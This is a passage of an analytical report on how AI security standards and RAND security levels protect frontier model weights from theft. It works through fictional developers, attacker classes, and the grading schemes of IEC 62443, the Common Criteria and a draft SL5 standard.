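The data security domain helps limit the damage. DSP-19 requires developers to document where they keep data, and the guidelines recommend including models and backups, which could reveal a forgotten checkpoint. DSP-02 requires disposal methods that leave data unrecoverable "by any forensic means". The guidelines recommend erasing training checkpoints cryptographically, by destroying the key to the encrypted file, and recording each deletion. This is better than the disposal rules in EN 304 223, which can miss old checkpoints. But DSP-16 bases retention periods on business requirements and the law, so the developer largely decides when to delete a checkpoint.

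DSP-17 requires protection for sensitive data throughout its life cycle, but most of the nearly 30 recommendations that accompany it concern customers' data, such as telling customers which countries their data may go to. The recommendations on encryption and continuous monitoring of access would also suit weights if the developer classified them as sensitive.

### What auditors look for

The logging controls relate most clearly to theft. LOG-03 requires a developer to monitor security events and send alerts. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to verify that the monitoring can detect "model exfiltration" and, as a separate item, attempts to extract model parameters. OWASP uses "model exfiltration" to mean building an imitation of a model by querying it, but the Alliance lists extraction separately, which suggests that it uses the term to mean moving the model's files out.

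Auditors should also ensure that logs record access to model weights (LOG-07) and that the developer can detect unauthorised attempts to decrypt model parameters (LOG-11). They check whether training logs are in a form that nobody can overwrite, "where feasible" (LOG-02). The logging covered by these checks is close to what RAND expects at SL2.

The developer still decides what triggers an alert. Suppose it sets the threshold at 50 gigabytes of outgoing data a day from the servers that hold a one-terabyte model. A thief who takes 40 gigabytes a day can copy the whole file in 25 days without reaching the threshold. If the thief compresses the weights to a tenth of their size, as RAND advises defenders to assume, the theft takes two and a half days. The auditor would check that the threshold exists, that alerts reach the right people and that the developer reviews its settings periodically.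 The guidelines set no maximum for outgoing data, so an auditor would have to argue from their own expertise that 50 gigabytes is too high.

Most of the other checks concern documents, configurations and records, but some are more thorough. For MDS-01, auditors carry out "deep code reviews" and assess the security of the training infrastructure. For I&S-09, a control on network defence, they check whether the developer routinely tests its defences against current threats. A demanding auditor could therefore ask whether anyone had ever tried to steal the weights in a simulated attack. The guidelines don't require that test, but they tell auditors to apply professional judgement and keep up with current practice.

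The audit's scope is another strength. A&A-02 requires an independent assessment at least once a year, and the auditor should confirm that the assessment covers training environments as well as deployment. Many ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, by comparison, list only products.

The Alliance doesn't seem to have edited its implementation and auditing guidelines together. The implementation guidelines mark MDS-12, on open models, as "Not Applicable" to model providers, yet the auditing guidelines list six checks for auditors to make at a model provider. For MDS-13, the auditing guidelines for model providers describe the duties of orchestrated service providers instead. These mistakes have little effect on weight theft, but they make it harder for a developer to know what an auditor will expect.

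### What the STAR levels measure

The Alliance's STAR for AI programme lets companies show that they follow the matrix. Bregkou describes two levels. For Level 1, a company completes the 320-question self-assessment and submits it to the STAR Registry. For Level 2, it is certified through a third-party audit.

STAR levels measure how much assurance outsiders have, not how strong the company's defences are. Suppose one developer encrypts its weights, logs access and lets 300 researchers read the files. An auditor confirms that it follows its own policies, so it reaches Level 2. A second developer keeps its weights behind hardware that limits how much data can leave, but it has only assessed itself, so it stays at Level 1. The first developer has the higher level even though its weights are much easier to steal. A customer could easily confuse STAR levels with RAND's security levels, especially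 because both start at 1 and go up.

Anthropic's STAR Registry entry, for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, predates version 1.1 of the matrix by eight months, so it can't be evidence that anyone has audited Anthropic against the current controls.

A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should also not assume that it already meets most of the matrix's controls, even though the Alliance's own comparison suggests that it does. According to Bregkou, 145 of the 247 controls have no gap with ISO/IEC 42001, 97 have a partial gap and only five have a full gap. But the data centre domain alone has 18 controls, including ones on surveillance cameras, cables and humidity. With only five full gaps, the Alliance must have counted at least 13 of these 18 as partly or fully covered by a standard that barely deals with physical security. It probably gave credit for broad duties, such as assessing risks.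 The Alliance was stricter with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, where it found 104 full gaps, mostly in infrastructure.

### Answers for the matrix

The AI Controls Matrix names model weights as an asset only in its implementation guidelines. None of the 92 control specifications in the encryption, data centre, data security, logging and Model Security domains uses the word "weights". The guidelines mention weights under at least ten controls, with more practical advice than in EN 304 223 itself.

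The AI Controls Matrix requires developers to keep model weights confidential if weights count as data, which is the natural reading. CEK-03 requires encryption, DCS-08 requires physical perimeters and DCS-03 requires authorisation for off-site transfers. A developer that followed the guidelines closely would probably reach RAND's SL2 and parts of SL3. But the controls on encryption, buildings and screening don't limit how many employees can read the weights or how much data can leave.

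The guidelines for MDS-06 recommend studying the techniques of "major threat actors", but they do not specify which of these actors a developer should be able to withstand. The recommended research also concerns attacks on the model's behaviour more than theft of its files.

The AI Controls Matrix has no levels of protection. Developers can match encryption to a model's sensitivity, but they define the sensitivity classes themselves. DCS-06 calls for classifying assets by "organizational business risk", which could understate the danger of a model whose theft would mostly harm other people. GRC-10 requires an assessment of an AI system's effects on society, but doesn't link the result to how strongly the weights should be protected.

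An outsider can check compliance with the matrix, and its auditing guidelines are more specific about weights than anything available for the UK Code or EN 304 223. An auditor can confirm that the developer logs access to the weights and monitors for exfiltration. Whether those measures would stop a particular attacker depends on thresholds and access rights that the developer chooses.

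## One developer that meets all five documents, and four attackers

A developer can adopt all five documents, so that each covers some of what the others leave out. Suppose a fictional company called Alder does this in good faith. The example is an analysis of what the texts allow, not evidence about any real company.

Alder has 600 employees and one closed frontier model with one terabyte of weights. It trains the model and serves it to customers from rented data centres. It holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has passed the outside audit for Level 2 of STAR for AI, the programme built on the AI Controls Matrix. It declares that it conforms to the UK Code and EN 304 223, and it uses ISO/IEC 27090 to guide its threat analysis.

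Alder has chosen these measures for its weights:

- The weights stay on servers in encrypted form, and a separate system holds the keys.
- 40 employees can read the decrypted weights, and each needs a physical security key to log in.
- A log that nobody can edit records every access, and an alert goes off if more than 5 gigabytes leave the weight servers in a day.
- Staff search for stray copies every week and delete old training checkpoints after 90 days.
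- Alder checks the background of new employees, and an accredited outside firm tests its whole network once a year.
- Each customer account has a query limit, and software looks for signs of systematic collection.

### What SL2 to SL4 would ask of Alder

The benchmarks in RAND's study of model weights show which security measures Alder has and which it lacks. They cover staff, testing and suppliers, as well as limits on who can read the weights.

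| Subject | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security updates on production systems | Within 21 days | Critical ones within 7 days | As SL3 |
| Security staff | A qualified team on call at all hours | At least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is more | About 100 people |
| Outside testing | An accredited firm reviews and attacks the system | An elite team gets the code and employee credentials | The team also has a record against foreign intelligence services |
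| Checks on staff | Phishing drills | Background checks; extensive screening every six months for people with access | Also a reliability programme and occasional integrity tests |
| Rented data centres | A standard cloud provider is enough | A dedicated network, on machines that no other customer uses | At least a separate room |
| Independent layers of defence | No number | Two | Four |
| Existing standards | NIST's Secure Software Development Framework | NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent; later CMMC 2.0 Level 3 | Controls equivalent to FedRAMP High |

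Alder's measures roughly match SL2. It would need 30 security staff to reach SL3 and about 100, a sixth of its workforce, to reach SL4.

The standards in the last row come from the US government. SP 800-171 sets requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. CMMC is the Defense Department's certification for such contractors, and its third level is meant to protect against persistent, highly capable attackers. FedRAMP is the federal programme for assessing cloud services.

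The mapping also appears in guidance for AI developers. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) links SL3 to SP 800-171 and SL4 to standards for high-impact systems. It also cites published tables that match controls in SP 800-171 and in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to controls in ISO/IEC 27001. A developer certified under ISO/IEC 27001 could therefore trace some of its controls to SL3.

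The developer could not claim SL3 on that basis, because SP 800-171 is only one entry in the SL3 benchmark. Another is the rule that staff cannot read the weights directly. Meeting existing baselines is not enough for SL5 either. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for most of the controls in existing high-security baselines and adds requirements of its own. The first draft postpones a detailed mapping from FedRAMP High until later revisions.

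The benchmarks are also less settled than they look in the table. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data, which some thought extremely useful and easy to live with and others thought ineffective and very disruptive. A developer that promises a particular level may not be promising to meet its benchmarks. Stelling and colleagues quote a company framework that aligns its levels with RAND's "security goals and principles" and explicitly not with the benchmarks.

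### A customer who imitates the model

This attacker opens accounts with Alder, collects its model's answers and trains another model on them. EN 304 223 requires controls against attacks through the customer interface (provision 5.2.2-2), and ISO/IEC 27090 explains the usual ones. Under LOG-03 in the AI Controls Matrix, auditors check that monitoring can detect attempts to extract the model's parameters. An auditor would accept Alder's query limits, a sample of its alerts and a record of how staff handled one of them.

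None of these texts specifies a limit on output. RAND mentions 100 tokens per second for each set of credentials at SL3 and estimates that copying all the weights through the interface would then probably take months. But training an imitation of the model may take far less output. If it took a billion tokens (an invented figure), one account would need 116 days at that rate, and fifty accounts would need just over two days.

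SL3 therefore also includes searching for unusual volumes across all of a user's sessions and across all users combined. At SL4, the developer also makes small random changes to the model's outputs. RAND considers these AI-specific measures less reliable than most of its others because the field is new.

The documents ensure that Alder has some defence against imitation. Whether the defence works depends on limits and alerts Alder sets itself, and nobody can yet say with much confidence where to set them.

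### An opportunist with a stolen password

An OC2 attacker is one capable person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Suppose this person obtains the password of one of the 40 employees who can read the weights. The login fails because the attacker does not have the employee's physical key.

EN 304 223 requires the developer to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access (5.2.1-4) and choose appropriate access controls (5.2.2-1). The AI Controls Matrix requires encryption (CEK-03), and its auditors check that logs record access to the weights (LOG-07). As evidence, an auditor would accept the login settings, the list of issued keys, a sample of the log and the outside firm's test report.

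The five documents help most against this attacker. A company that kept unencrypted weights on an open file share would fail several of these checks, so the documents rule out the worst mistakes. They also help with blind spots, which RAND calls the most important concern at SL2. EN 304 223 requires an inventory of assets, and an auditor can compare Alder's inventory with the results of its weekly searches. Alder would have to explain any copy that appears in only one of them.

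But Alder chose to use a hardware key. At SL1 the second step of a login is usually a code from a text message or an app, and a hardware key becomes necessary only at SL2. The clauses that cover the weights don't distinguish between codes and hardware keys. An attacker who already has a password can sometimes intercept a text message or talk an employee into reading out the code, so the choice of method may well determine whether the theft succeeds.

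### An employee who takes a bribe

Suppose one of the 40 agrees to copy the weights for money. This employee has a password, a physical key and a good reason to open the file.

The relevant clauses mostly concern who gets access. HRS-01 in the AI Controls Matrix requires a policy on background checks for new employees. EN 304 223 requires least privilege in development environments (5.2.2-3), and DCS-03 requires authorisation before anyone moves data to another site. The auditor would look at screening records, the list of people with access and why each is on it, and the approvals for off-site copies. All of these records could be in order when the theft happens.

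RAND points out that recruiters can pose as someone else and fit their story to the employee's beliefs. The employee may not know who is paying, or may not think of the payment as a bribe. Colleagues are a better source of warnings. RAND cites a US Defense Department report in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. SL3 therefore adds training in what to report, as well as the repeated screening.

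Alder's monitoring might catch the employee, but the documents do not ensure that it will. EN 304 223 requires operators to analyse logs, and AI News describes the aim as detecting "data drift" or gradual changes in behaviour that could point to a breach. Copying the weights causes no such change and looks like ordinary work in the access log.

That leaves the alert on outgoing data, which the employee can avoid by sending just under 5 gigabytes a day. At that rate, the employee could take the weights, compressed to a tenth of their size, in about three weeks. On SL3's output-limited server, at RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, the same theft would take more than 28 years.

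Alder could use either arrangement and conform to all five documents. The theft succeeds because of the arrangement it chose, but the documents gave it no reason to choose the other.

### A state team with a year to spend

An OC4 operation has about 100 people, a year, up to $10 million and the resources of a state. It can also exploit software vulnerabilities that the vendors don't know about, so installing updates promptly does not stop it. If the team takes control of a server that decrypts the weights, it can get them without a password or a physical key.

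The benchmarks address this through redundancy. Each independent layer should hold even if all the others fail, and testers attack each one separately. If any layer fails, the whole system fails the test. Alder has several defences but has never checked whether any of them would hold on its own, and the five documents do not call for such a test.

The clauses that apply here are about analysis. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment, and EN 304 223 requires Alder to analyse threats and manage the risks (5.1.3-1). In its assessment, Alder rates theft by a state as unlikely and accepts the risk. An auditor would have little basis for rejecting that assessment.

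Alder could easily have rated the likelihood too low. A common way to rate likelihood is to estimate what an attack would cost, for instance $500,000 to buy or develop a way into a web browser. RAND warns that this misleads when the attacker is a state, which may already own the tool and can use it again at little extra cost.

Repeated attempts also make a successful attack more likely. Suppose Alder's defences would stop 95 percent of OC4 operations, which is much better than a company at SL2 should expect. If one or more states made ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

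Alder's rented data centres are another weakness. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot provide the isolation SL4 needs, though a more specialised one might. The enclave and the isolated room that the guidance recommends are both optional, so Alder can conform while renting a standard service. It could ask for an audit of the cloud company under the AI Controls Matrix, but that audit would have the same limits as Alder's own.

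The state team would probably get the weights, and an investigation might find that Alder had complied with all five documents. The documents would be more responsible for this than Alder, because none of them requires or recommends that a developer be able to withstand such a team.

### A weaker company with the same certificates

Birch, also fictional, is the same size as Alder and has the same kind of model and the same attestations. But wherever a document allows more than one option, Birch takes the cheapest one it can defend.

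| Choice | Alder | Birch | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can read the weights | 40 | 250 | SL2: the relevant development team; SL3: nobody directly |
| Second step of a login | Physical key | Code by text message | SL2: physical key |
| Alert on outgoing data | 5 gigabytes a day | 200 gigabytes a day | SL3: hard limits on output from flexible access |
| Search for stray copies | Weekly | At the yearly inventory | SL2: prevent them or search regularly |
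| Old checkpoints | Deleted after 90 days | All kept, in 60 full copies | SL3: a few centrally managed locations |
| Outside test | Whole network | Customer interface only, for one week | SL2: the system that holds the weights |

Birch has a reason for each of these. Its researchers need the weights to find faults and study the model, and their usual tools require full access. The high threshold avoids false alarms when staff move checkpoints between servers. The company keeps old checkpoints for research, and the AI Controls Matrix bases retention on business requirements.

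Birch can even cite RAND for its list of controls. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a separate catalogue, has six headline controls for the weights of deployed models, which cover role-based access, storage on servers instead of local devices, and several forms of encryption. RAND's full list has 19 controls, matched to threats such as model theft and poisoning. Neither list grades its controls by attacker. Birch can carry out all six and still let 250 people read the weights, because all 250 are "authorized personnel".

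An auditor could well object to that number. EN 304 223 requires least privilege, so a strict assessor might ask Birch to justify each person's access and reject "researcher" as a reason, while a more lenient one might accept a short description of the role. The minimum the documents require therefore depends partly on who checks compliance, and Birch checks its own compliance with the UK Code and EN 304 223.

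The two companies differ most in how they would fare against the opportunist and the employee. At Birch, the opportunist can target 250 people's passwords, compared with 40 at the other company, and the only other check on each login is a text message. Birch is probably between SL1 and SL2, and the opportunist has a fair chance of succeeding.

If each employee with access has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of agreeing to copy the weights, the chance that at least one agrees is about 2 percent a year at Alder and 12 percent at Birch. These figures are invented, but for any small individual probability, the risk rises almost in proportion to the number of people with access. Copying is also much easier at Birch, where an employee could move the compressed weights out in a single day without triggering an alert.

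Both companies are vulnerable to imitation, and Birch is somewhat more vulnerable if its query limits are as loose as its other settings. The difference between the companies hardly matters against the state team, because neither has defences designed for that attacker.

Birch is still better protected than a company that follows none of the documents. It encrypts its weights, logs access to them, checks new staff and has a list of where its copies were at the last inventory. These measures should stop most amateurs and some opportunists.

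A customer or government cannot tell from the attestations which of the two companies it is dealing with. If Alder moved its weights to physically separate installations with hardware limits on output, and met every other measure in the SL4 benchmark, it would still hold the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and STAR level. A company with these attestations could be anywhere from just above SL1 to SL4.

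### The five documents against the five questions

The gap between Alder and Birch comes mainly from the columns on attackers and levels, where none of the documents has a positive answer.

| Document | Names weights as an asset? | Requires confidentiality? | Names an attacker? | Has levels of protection? | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No; "models" appear as an example in guidance | No; it depends on the developer's risk assessment | No | No | Yes, against the developer's own plan |
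| ISO/IEC 27090 | Names AI models, a broader class | No; guidance only | No; it classifies techniques | Apparently not | No certificate, but auditors can use it as a reference |
| UK Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, with "proportionate" protections | No | No | Partly; the strength of protection is open to interpretation |
| EN 304 223 | Yes | Yes, in the same words | No | No | Partly; the assessment method was still in development in January 2026 |
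| AI Controls Matrix | Only in its guidelines | Yes, if weights count as data | No | No; STAR levels measure assurance | Yes, through a third-party audit at STAR Level 2 |

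## Security standards that grade protection by attacker

None of the five AI documents names an attacker or defines levels of protection, but two older international standards do both. IEC 62443 covers industrial control systems, such as those that run power grids and chemical plants. The Common Criteria cover products such as smartcard chips. Committees wrote both standards, so the need to reach agreement can't by itself explain why the AI documents don't grade protection. A third text, the SL5 Standard for AI Security, is a draft written for frontier developers.

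### IEC 62443: four levels for industrial plants

The IEC develops the IEC 62443 series with the International Society of Automation. According to IEC's background page on the series, its four security levels match the required measures to the strength of a potential adversary. The levels are named SL1 to SL4 but are unrelated to RAND's, so calling them "IEC levels" helps avoid confusion.

The definitions combine four properties of the attacker. Those for levels 2 to 4 come from *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on IT security risk assessment, and the one for level 1 comes from *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of industrial security. The typical attackers in the last column are only an interpretation, taken from OT Security Notes (2026), a set of course notes.

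| IEC level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; the violation is casual or accidental | – | – | – | Someone who makes a mistake |
| 2 | Simple | Few | Generic | Low | Amateurs with ready-made tools; disgruntled employees |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate | Organised crime; politically motivated hackers |
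| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High | States |

The IEC level numbers don't match RAND's. The course notes put disgruntled employees at level 2, while RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates at OC3.

The standard applies these definitions through its requirements, many of which have a basic version and one or more enhancements for higher levels. A simple example is requirement CR 1.1, which covers how a component such as a controller recognises its human users.

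| IEC level | What the component must be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identify and authenticate all human users |
| 2 | Also identify each user uniquely |
| 3 | Also use multi-factor authentication on every interface |
| 4 | The same as at level 3 |

At level 1, a whole shift could share one "operator" account. At level 2, each person needs their own account, so the plant's staff can tell who changed a setting. At level 3, an attacker can't get in with a stolen password alone.

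An assessor could therefore fail a level 3 component that accepted only a password, without arguing about what is proportionate. But the level 3 enhancement doesn't specify the second factor, so a code sent by text message, like the one at the fictional company Birch, would probably pass. Level 4 adds nothing to this requirement, even though the attacker is now a state, so any extra protection has to come from other requirements.

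### Seven levels for one zone

A plant operator first divides its system into zones, which are groups of assets with similar risks, and conduits, which are the connections between zones. For each zone or conduit, it then sets a separate target level for each of seven groups of requirements. IEC's background page gives the example (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), where each number is the level for one group.

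| Group of requirements | Target in the example |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 3 |
| Use control (what each user may do) | 3 |
| System integrity | 3 |
| Data confidentiality | 1 |
| Restricted data flow | 2 |
| Timely response to events | 1 |
| Resource availability | 3 |

These targets would suit a plant where sabotage could injure people but leaked temperature readings would harm nobody. An operator with a secret manufacturing recipe might instead set confidentiality at 3. PLCnext's *Foundational Requirements (FR) and System Requirements (SR)*, the documentation of an industrial control platform, explains that the confidentiality requirements protect communication channels and stored data against disclosure by an attacker with the means, resources, skills and motivation of the chosen level. EN 304 223 requires only "proportionate protections" for confidential weights,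 without specifying how capable an attacker they must withstand.

The operator then compares its targets with what its equipment can do. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Industrial Communication Networks* (2013), a synopsis of part 3-3 of the series, distinguishes the target level from the capability level of a control system. Suppose the target for use control is 3 and a controller reaches only 2. The operator can replace the controller or add a "compensating countermeasure", such as a separate device that checks users' permissions before passing on their commands. Adding a countermeasure lets plants keep old equipment, but someone has to judge whether the substitute is as strong.

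Three things probably made this grading possible. Many plants use similar controllers and networks, so a committee could write one list of functions for all of them. The enhancements let manufacturers build on a lower level instead of starting again. The operator, who knows what would happen if a zone failed, chooses the target level, and the standard fixes what each level requires.

### What IEC levels cost, and how far to trust them

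Higher levels cost more to meet. In the practitioner's blog *IEC62443*, Wypior counts 30 additional requirements or enhancements when a system moves from level 2 to level 3. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* notes that setting the same level in all seven groups would create demanding and sometimes unnecessary requirements. Setting a separate target for each group therefore also saves money.

Security measures can also make a plant more dangerous. If an operator mistypes a password three times during an emergency, an account lockout might prevent a shutdown. Under the standard, security measures should therefore not be able to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures.

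The IECEE, the IEC's conformity assessment system, certifies products, control systems and development processes. A product certificate mainly covers capability, so a plant can buy a certified controller that supports multi-factor authentication and leave the feature switched off. Part 2-2 of the series is meant to cover the plant itself, using a method that combines technical security levels with the maturity of the surrounding processes.

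*Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (2023), a study of flaws in industrial products, found certified products with problems that the standards should have caught. It also found vendors claiming "SL3/SL4" for products that were not certified at those levels. The study attributes the missed problems partly to functional testing, which checks whether a feature is present. For example, a tester might see a login screen on an engineer's software and conclude that the controller requires authentication. But if only that software checks the password, an attacker can write their own software and send commands straight to the controller.

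The study also calls terms such as "moderate resources" and "sophisticated means" opaque. The objection is fair because the IEC definitions give no budgets, team sizes or durations. A manufacturer and an assessor could both accept the definition of level 3 and imagine very different attackers. RAND's classes are much more concrete. OC3, for example, specifies a budget of $1 million and a team of ten.

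Another problem is that the four properties don't always rise together. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) describes a German proposal that starts from separate scores for an attacker's resources, know-how and motivation. But an attacker with plenty of money and few skills can hire experts, so scoring the two separately may understate the threat. Motivation is also hard to separate from where the attacker is and how easily someone could trace the attack, so the proposal drops its separate score.

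The IEC levels still have some use despite their vague definitions of the attacker. The requirements at each level are fixed and fairly specific, so a buyer can tell that a level 3 component must offer more than a level 2 one. The buyer can be less sure that the component would stop the attacker named in the definition.

### The Common Criteria: points for each attack

The Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, put much more weight on attacking the product. A laboratory looks for ways to defeat a product's security, estimates the effort each one takes, and converts that effort into a point total that measures "attack potential". A product is considered stronger if its easiest successful attack requires more points.

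The Common Criteria (2022) evaluation methodology, a manual for laboratories, scores five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for a day or less; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to two weeks; 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
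| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is information that the manufacturer shares under a non-disclosure agreement. "Sensitive" knowledge stays within particular teams, and only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. "Easy" access means less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples of it.

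The table leaves out the attacker's motivation. The methodology discusses motivation at length but concludes that, except at the extremes, nobody can derive the probability of an attack from it. Motivation instead influences which level a manufacturer aims for.

A manufacturer chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, before the evaluation. If an attack succeeds, its score determines which levels the product can still pass.

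| Points for the attack | Attack potential required | Highest level the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

### A worked calculation

The methodology gives the example of a system in which people log in at unguarded terminals with a four- to six-digit number. The digits must all be different, and sequences such as 4567 are not allowed.

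In the worst case, a user picks only four digits. That leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible numbers. Seven of these are rising sequences and seven are falling, so the attacker has to consider 5,040 − 14 = 5,026. On average, the attacker finds the right number after trying half of them, or 2,513.

The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess. But the count resets to zero after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it. At that rate, the 2,513 guesses the attack needs take about 42 hours.

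This is more than a day and less than a week, so it scores 1 point for time. A layman can do it with public knowledge and standard equipment, which adds no points. The methodology gives a total of 1. It also describes the access as easy, which should add another point under its own table, but the system fails at every level with either total.

An auditor with a checklist might have approved the same system because it has rules for choosing numbers, advice for users and a lock after repeated failures. The calculation shows that these measures together would delay an untrained person by less than two days.

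Attacks on stronger products involve more factors. Suppose a laboratory extracts a secret key from a chip. The attack takes six weeks (7 points) and requires an expert (6), documents that the manufacturer shares under a non-disclosure agreement (3), easy access to a few samples (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 21, so the chip could pass AVA_VAN.4 but not AVA_VAN.5.

### How a laboratory tests the product

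The manufacturer first writes a "security target", which describes the product, the threats it should resist and the AVA_VAN level the manufacturer claims for it. The laboratory then looks for weaknesses, and the search becomes more thorough as the level rises. From AVA_VAN.3, the search should include conference papers and university theses as well as public lists of known flaws. From AVA_VAN.4, the laboratory must also plan a systematic examination of all the design evidence the manufacturer supplied.

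The evaluators turn what they find into attack scenarios and calculate the points for each. If the calculation doesn't settle whether an attack would work, they try it. They compare every successful attack with the claimed level, and the product fails if even one is easier than that level allows.

The evaluators don't always carry out the full attack. If they recover part of a key and show how to get the rest, they may estimate the remaining effort. They may also use values between those in the table when a case falls near a boundary.

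Public certificates show which attacker grade a product passed and who tested it. For example, BSI, the German federal office for information security, certified a family of Infineon smartcard chips at AVA_VAN.5 under the EU's version of the scheme, and the certificate names TÜV Informationstechnik as the testing laboratory (BSI, 2026). An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could not show either of these things for a developer's weights.

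Grading by attack works well for chips because a laboratory can buy or borrow many copies, open them up and destroy a few. It also depends on experts who keep adjusting the scores. According to the methodology, its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need changes for particular technologies. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, compared the general table with the one for smartcards, which scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) adapts the method to those devices and treats access to samples as a separate factor.

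All this takes a lot of skilled work from both the laboratory and the manufacturer, and a major change to the product can mean doing part of it again. The certificate for the Infineon chips has "V7" in its number, which suggests that it is the seventh version. One way to limit the work is to fix the evaluation time in advance, as the European standard EN 17640 does. According to iTeh's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), the standard gives estimated work units for each task and still includes a method for calculating attack potential. However, evaluators may run out of time before they find the best attack.

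### Where the scores mislead

Small disagreements between evaluators can change the result. In the chip example, an evaluator who classed the manufacturer's documents as sensitive instead of restricted would give them 7 points instead of 3. The total would rise from 21 to 25, and the chip would pass AVA_VAN.5 even though the attack would still work as before.

Laboratories can also miss an attack. In 2024, the security researcher Thomas Roche published EUCLEAK, an attack on an Infineon cryptographic library. He could recover a chip's secret key by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. The affected products included some YubiKeys, a popular brand of the physical security keys that RAND expects at SL2. Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* reports that the flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level.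 heise online's *EUCLEAK* adds that some BSI-certified products apparently had the flaw and needed new certificates.

EUCLEAK required physical access to the key and about €11,000 of equipment, so a beginner would be unlikely to carry it out. It doesn't show that the points table is wrong, but a score is based on the easiest attack the evaluators found, and a product may have an easier one that they missed. This limitation would matter more against a state, which may know of unpublished attacks.

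The top level, AVA_VAN.5, also requires less protection than its "High" attack potential label suggests. An attack that takes one expert seven months, with public knowledge, unlimited access and ordinary equipment, scores 25 (19 for time and 6 for expertise), so a product with this known weakness can pass. RAND's OC4 operation, by comparison, has about 100 people and a year. Resistance to "High" attack potential therefore does not mean a product is safe from a determined state.

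GlobalPlatform's presentation lists further limits. The method was developed around physical attacks on smartcards, but remote attacks matter more for networked devices. These devices also get regular updates, which smartcards often can't. And the method doesn't really address multi-part attacks. The methodology warns that weaknesses which look hard to exploit individually may be easier to exploit in combination, but its table doesn't calculate this effect.

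Buyers can also mistake a product's "evaluation assurance level" for a measure of how secure it is. The Common Criteria have seven of these levels, EAL1 to EAL7, and they are better known than the AVA_VAN levels. As *How to Quantify the Security Level of Embedded Systems?* (2021) points out, a higher EAL means more testing and not necessarily a more secure product. Buyers can misread the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR levels in a similar way. Unlike STAR, the Common Criteria also have a scale for attackers, and the certificate for the Infineon chips lists a grade on both scales.

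### The SL5 Standard: a draft for AI developers

The SL5 Standard bases protection for frontier AI on the attacker it must withstand. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026. It adopts RAND's definition of SL5 and RAND's top class of attacker, OC5, so the draft has only one level of protection, which is tied to that class.

The draft is mainly meant for a developer close to automating its own AI research. Such a company might gain more from running its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could be willing to cut the model off from the internet. The draft protects "covered models", the models that the developer itself decides are capable enough to need SL5. It also protects research secrets and the models' inputs and outputs.

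The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft, began work in March 2025. It says its technical track has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The acknowledgments list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, a former security chief of Google DeepMind and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. They include a note that being listed does not imply endorsement, so the list does not commit these companies to adopting the standard.

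### What an overlay does

The draft is an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal departments generally use to protect their information systems, as MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* explains. Many of the controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to run a test or which actions need a second person's approval. An overlay fills in some of these blanks and adds guidance for a particular purpose, while the original text stays in force.

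This lets a company that already follows the catalogue see what is new, and it saves the drafters from rewriting basic rules on passwords or backups. Version 0.1 adds to 43 controls, and the table shows four of them.

| Control | What the catalogue requires | What the SL5 draft adds | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-7(10), exfiltration | Prevent data from leaving without permission, and test this | Hardware that limits how much data can leave the systems holding the weights | The limit, and how often to test it |
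| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Two people approve actions that the organisation selects | At least one must belong to the most trusted group of staff if the action involves weights | The full list of actions |
| PE-2(3), unescorted access | Restrict who can enter without an escort | Only the most trusted group, and always at least two people | Whether a private company can vet them well enough |
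| SA-4, purchasing | Put security requirements in contracts | AI chips that protect a model even from the computer they are installed in; shielded racks | How much shielding the racks need |

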